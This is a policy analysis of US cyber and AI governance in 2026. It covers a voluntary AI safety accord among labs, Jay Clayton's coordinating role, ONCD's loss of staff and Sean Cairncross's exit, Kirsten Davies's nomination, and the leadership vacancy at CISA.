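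The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

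Officials believe the accord is stronger than it looks. Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and others told Curi that audits and reports to company boards have serious implications under securities law. A company that misled investors about a bad audit could face legal trouble. That risk gives executives a reason to be honest about what an auditor finds, but it sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

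Cairncross took a similar position two days after the accord, when he warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to counter China and secure critical infrastructure, CyberScoop reported. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also says that government should work with innovators and "not stifle them".

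The best argument for this position is that AI changes faster than law. Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to regulate as though knowledge were fixed. That is a good reason not to write technical limits into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require tests, because officials can update the tests. Under the June order, the agencies must already "develop and maintain" their benchmarks. A law could make the review compulsory and leave its content to the agencies.

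The export controls are also awkward for Cairncross's position. They interrupted an American lab's business more abruptly than a 30-day review would have, and they came from an administration that had rejected compulsory rules. Companies may prefer a predictable requirement to a voluntary scheme backed by sudden intervention. Other critics worry more about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, wanted clear federal accountability, and safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI.

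### Clayton takes over the coordination

In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rather than Cairncross to coordinate the government's work on AI. Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" for this purpose (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

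The group has 120 days to prepare recommendations for the president. Its three vice chairs are Kupor, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson. Curi describes an administration split between people such as Bessent and Wiles, who have quietly encouraged some oversight, and others such as Sacks and Michael, who fear that it would slow development or reduce competition. Clayton's job is to bring some order to this debate.

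The choice left the government's main civilian cyber bodies with little part in the work. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), although the June order had given it a leading part in defending civilian systems and designing the framework. The National Cyber Director was neither chair nor vice chair. There was a case for choosing someone else, since AI policy is much wider than cybersecurity. But the June order was mainly a response to cyber threats, and Congress had created ONCD to coordinate the response to those.

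### Was ONCD driving the response?

Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thought it was unclear whether ONCD was driving the response to Mythos. He published his article the day Trump signed the order but treated the order as shelved, so his evidence comes from the weeks before. He relied on reports that Bessent had pushed for action while Cairncross hesitated, and that several officials and industry figures doubted Cairncross had the expertise to lead.

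Cairncross could have had more influence than the public record suggests. Frazier himself mentions several sources who expected Cairncross to lead the next steps, and Isenstadt and Curi reported that he was "involved in key decisions" as the administration improvised its AI team. Private advice is seldom made public, particularly when the framework it may have shaped is secret.

Even so, events after 2 June mostly support Frazier's view. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the main work under the order, Commerce handled the reviews and the export controls, and Clayton got the coordinating role.

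Frazier is less convincing on the cause. He partly blames the office's weak legal powers, but Bessent and Sacks both swayed the president, even though Bessent had no statutory mandate to coordinate cyber policy and Sacks no longer held the AI post. Cairncross had the mandate and was supposed to have access to the president as well. He may also have wanted less than Bessent did, since an official who distrusts AI regulation has little reason to hurry an order along. His apparent passivity could have reflected a policy preference as much as weakness.

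Frazier proposes three reforms:

- The president should invest more in ONCD so that it can recruit and keep technical experts.
- Congress should give the director "primary responsibility" for developing and coordinating cyber strategy and "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks. It should also let the office make sure that agencies' regulations do not conflict.
- Congress should give the office authority to oversee cyber investments across the executive branch.

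His model for the second reform is the United States trade representative. The State Department led trade negotiations until 1962, when Congress created a separate representative because it did not want foreign policy to steer trade decisions. By the end of the 1970s, the law gave the representative primary responsibility for trade policy.

The comparison is useful but limited, because the trade representative has negotiations to conduct, while other agencies would still test models and defend networks even if ONCD had a stronger title. A new statute also would not have obliged Trump to warn Cairncross before shelving the order in May. Giving the director authority over spending would change more, since he can currently only review budgets and advise on them.

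Adding experts could help ONCD soonest and would not require a new law. If the office could assess an AI model's hacking ability itself, it could offer the Treasury or the chief of staff more than its director's connections. Trump's budget would instead have kept the office at 85 full-time staff and cut its funding by $3 million.

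## Staff departures and the change of director in November 2026

### Posts, money and people

Trump's budget included 85 posts for ONCD, the same number it had in June 2025, when Defense One (2025) reported that the administration's first request would cut the office's funding by $2 million without changing its staffing. Trump had been president for five months by then, so the figure is only a rough guide to the office's size under Biden.

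Lawfare wrote that Cairncross had to do "more with slightly less". The $3 million cut in the 2027 request would leave the office roughly $17 million, or $200,000 a post for salaries and all other expenses. The office would struggle to absorb the cut without leaving some posts empty.

Budget requests count posts, some of which may be vacant. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) pointed to several reports that the office had shrunk during Trump's second term, but gave no number.

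### Who left in 2026

The office lost much of its senior policy staff when two people left in the first half of the year. Alexandra Seymour, a deputy policy official, was preparing to leave in May, just before Trump signed the AI order, and had gone by the end of June. She had advised the Senate Commerce Committee on AI and quantum technology and co-founded an association for congressional staff who work on AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026). She had also worked at the NSC and the Pentagon in Trump's first term. ONCD was trying to take a leading role in AI and cyber policy at the time, and she was one of the few people there with a background in both.

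Thomas Lind, the head of policy and Cairncross's senior adviser, left in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described his planned exit as a further loss of technical expertise for the administration. In October he joined OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the government was reviewing. Otto (2026) reported in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* that other senior staff left after the AI order, including an adviser who had taken part in the early policy negotiations, but did not name them.

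The office gained one senior official in June, when CISA's infrastructure security chief moved there, but this set off a reshuffle at CISA, which was already short of staff. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) also describes a significant decline in morale at ONCD. Several unnamed people linked the decline partly to misgivings in government and industry about how the office was handling AI and cybersecurity, and said some staff were thinking of leaving.

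The disagreement with Bessent had also deepened. Axios reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI security, though a White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together.

It is hard to tell how much these troubles contributed to the departures, since White House staff also leave for ordinary reasons such as better pay. But the departures hurt Cairncross more than they would have hurt a technical expert, because he had promised the Senate that he would rely on his staff's advice.

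### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft, Chase Bank, air traffic control and the NSA's classified network. The air traffic control failure grounded all flights in the country for more than four hours on Friday 13 November. A contractor caused it while replacing old copper wire at a radio facility in Arkansas, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026).

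Officials said the outages were not attacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that they were separate and associated with "maintenance and technical changes". Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98% confident" that malicious foreign activity was not responsible, but that he had never seen so many in so short a time. Democrats in Congress also said the failures did not look like cyberattacks.

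AI may still have contributed indirectly. Otto reported that officials blamed the outages on a rush to fix software flaws that AI had found. Hurried repairs can break working systems, but they do not explain the flight grounding, which began with a wire.

Despite the reassurances, even some of Trump's firm allies accused the administration of lying or hiding the cause of the outages, according to Associated Press' *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026). Trump, who was travelling in Asia, said that "things like that happen". A former CISA official told Sabin that the episode showed the administration was weak at communicating about cybersecurity.

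Clayton, Mullin and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had the most prominent roles in that communication, although the National Cyber Director would have been an obvious choice for it. On 16 November Cairncross gave his last public interview in the job at a conference in Menlo Park, California.

### Did Cairncross resign or did Trump fire him?

Cairncross's exit became public on the evening of 19 November. A White House official confirmed it to CBS News (*White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says*, 2026), and cabinet members announced on social media that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace him. The White House formally announced her selection the next day (*President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director*, 2026). Cairncross said in a statement that it had been "the honor of a lifetime" to serve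 Trump (Stanciuc, *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*, 2026).

The only explanations for his exit come from unnamed people, who contradict one another. Some said that Stephen Miller, Trump's new chief of staff, had forced him out. Others pointed to the elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won control of the Senate from January. Hanson (2026) notes in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* that every Trump nominee will need Democratic votes from then on.

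| What they said | Who said it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Cairncross did not want to serve two more years and left in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before January. The parting was amicable. | Two sources | Axios (Isenstadt and Curi) |
| He resigned of his own accord. | A senior White House official and another person | Semafor, as reported by Stanciuc |
| Miller pushed him out. One source said he "lacked the strong cyber credentials". | Two White House officials | Axios, as reported by Stanciuc |
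| Trump backed his firing. The official added that replacing him was one of Miller's first tasks. | A White House official and another person | Semafor, as reported by Stanciuc |
| Trump "fully supported" firing him. | A person close to the White House | Reuters, as reported by Stanciuc |
| The White House let him go, and Trump agreed because he thought Cairncross lacked the proper credentials. | A White House official | The Hill, as reported by Inquisitr |
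| The White House let him go. | A White House official | NewsNation, as reported by Hanson |
| Trump fired him. | A source close to the White House | Fox Business, as reported by Hanson |

The two versions may differ less than they seem to. If a chief of staff tells an official to leave and the official resigns, one side can call it a firing and the other a resignation. The distinction has no legal effect here, because the director serves only as long as the president wants.

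Eight sources in the table described a dismissal, more than described a voluntary exit. But the same officials may have spoken to several outlets, so those eight sources could be as few as three people.

The timing fits a dismissal slightly better. If Cairncross had planned his exit to leave time for a confirmation, the White House could have had a nomination ready. Instead it first made Davies acting director, although Axios reported from the start that she was the administration's choice for the permanent post.

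His credentials cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump had known about them since 2025. By November, the outages had drawn attention to cybersecurity, and Cairncross had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. The White House also had a different chief of staff. In June, Trump's AI order had made Cairncross the link between the agencies and Susie Wiles, then chief of staff. That role would have helped him much less once her successor wanted to replace him.

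### Davies and the nomination

Davies spent only a few days as acting director. On 22 November a White House official said the support she had received had convinced Trump to nominate her as permanent director (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). Matishak (2026), in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, attributes that support to leaders in industry and government.

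Federal rules prevent Davies from acting as director while she is the formal nominee for the job, according to Webindia123's *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate* (2026). She therefore had to step aside, and became a senior adviser in the office until the Senate confirms her. Clayton became acting director. Trump sent Davies's nomination to the Senate on 30 November. As of 5 December there were no reports of a hearing or a vote.

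That leaves the Republican majority about four weeks, including the holidays, to confirm Davies. Cairncross waited more than a month for a vote after the committee approved him. Davies has an advantage because the Senate already examined her background when it confirmed her for her Pentagon job about a year ago.

Davies has worked in technology for nearly two decades, whereas Cairncross's background was in law, party politics and foreign aid. Before joining the Pentagon, she was chief information security officer, the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems, at Estée Lauder and then at Unilever. She also ran security for Barclays Africa and held cybersecurity posts at Hewlett Packard and Siemens. At the Pentagon she oversees information technology and cybersecurity strategy, including the replacement of ageing systems.

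She would also bring different expertise from the first two directors, both NSA veterans. She has spent most of her career at companies, which should help her judge what ONCD can reasonably ask of them.

She has less experience of White House politics. A company's security chief can usually get the chief executive to settle a dispute with another department, but the National Cyber Director faces cabinet secretaries who have their own access to the president, as Cairncross found with Bessent. Her year at the Pentagon will have taught her something about large bureaucracies. The "overwhelming" support suggests that she has allies, though Cairncross also arrived with plenty of endorsements.

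### Clayton's three jobs

Clayton became director of national intelligence in August and began coordinating AI policy in October. He is now also acting National Cyber Director, which used to be a full-time job.

The administration argues that the jobs overlap and the arrangement will be short. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton intends to serve only until the Senate confirms Davies. A White House official told Isenstadt and Curi that Clayton had already worked closely with ONCD, the NSC and the NSA through his AI role. The administration's argument has some merit. Much of the year's AI policy concerned hacking, and the Treasury and ONCD had wasted time disputing who should deal with it. A single coordinator with the president's confidence could settle such disputes faster.

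Davies can also take over work that Cairncross left unfinished. According to Otto, Cairncross was supposed to co-lead a working group tracking a nonbinding AI security commitment by the major labs. If that commitment is September's accord, its first deadlines fall on 31 December, probably too early for Davies to have taken over.

A former CISA official suggested to Sabin that the change could give Clayton more influence over federal cybersecurity decisions and concentrate authority in the White House. As director, Clayton gains few powers of command, but he no longer has a separate adviser who might disagree with him.

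The two jobs can conflict when an intelligence agency discovers a software flaw. The agency may want to keep the flaw secret to spy on foreign targets, while an official responsible for defending American networks will usually want the manufacturer to fix it before someone else finds it. Normally the director of national intelligence and the National Cyber Director can each make their case to the president, but for now Clayton holds both jobs and has to make both cases.

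The June AI order has a similar problem. When the NSA consults the National Cyber Director about covered frontier models, the advice it gets is now less independent, because Clayton holds that post and also oversees the NSA as intelligence director.

His time is limited too. By July his intelligence office had a little more than half the staff it had when Trump returned to power, after losing about 200 people since 1 June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). On 22 November he appeared on three Sunday television programmes to explain the outages, and on one he declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Companies trying to protect themselves need someone in government who can tell them what happened in such attacks, and an intelligence chief has good reasons to keep quiet.

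These objections matter less if Davies arrives before January, but the arrangement could last for months if the Senate delays her confirmation. One former senior cyber official already thought the constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place".

### The empty post at CISA

CISA has no Senate-confirmed director either. Nick Andersen runs it as acting director, so temporary heads now lead both of the main civilian cyber bodies.

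Trump's nominee to lead CISA is Michael LoSapio, who oversees information security at the data-analysis company Palantir. His Senate hearing on 19 November, hours before the news about Cairncross, went badly. Democrat Elissa Slotkin asked whether he supported cutting 1,000 people and $385 million from the agency. *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026) reports that LoSapio said he could not comment on the agency's current state because he was "coming from the private sector". He told another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, that he would look for gaps and ask for more resources if the agency needed them.

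The cuts were public and LoSapio was applying to run the agency, so he had less reason than most newcomers to decline to judge it. He did more damage to his nomination with his answers to questions that had little to do with cybersecurity, when he refused to say who won the 2020 presidential election and denied that anyone had attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, then said they would place holds on his nomination. The holds are meant to keep him out of any group of nominees that the Senate approves together before January. Republican leaders could still give him a separate vote, but that would take scarce time that Davies also needs.

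CISA continues to support LoSapio, and a spokesperson praised his technical expertise and real-world experience. The agency is also trying to reverse some of its losses. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, while the acting director was telling staff about plans to hire more than 300 people. By November, Andersen had about 400 candidates in hiring or security clearance and planned to recruit at least 600 more.
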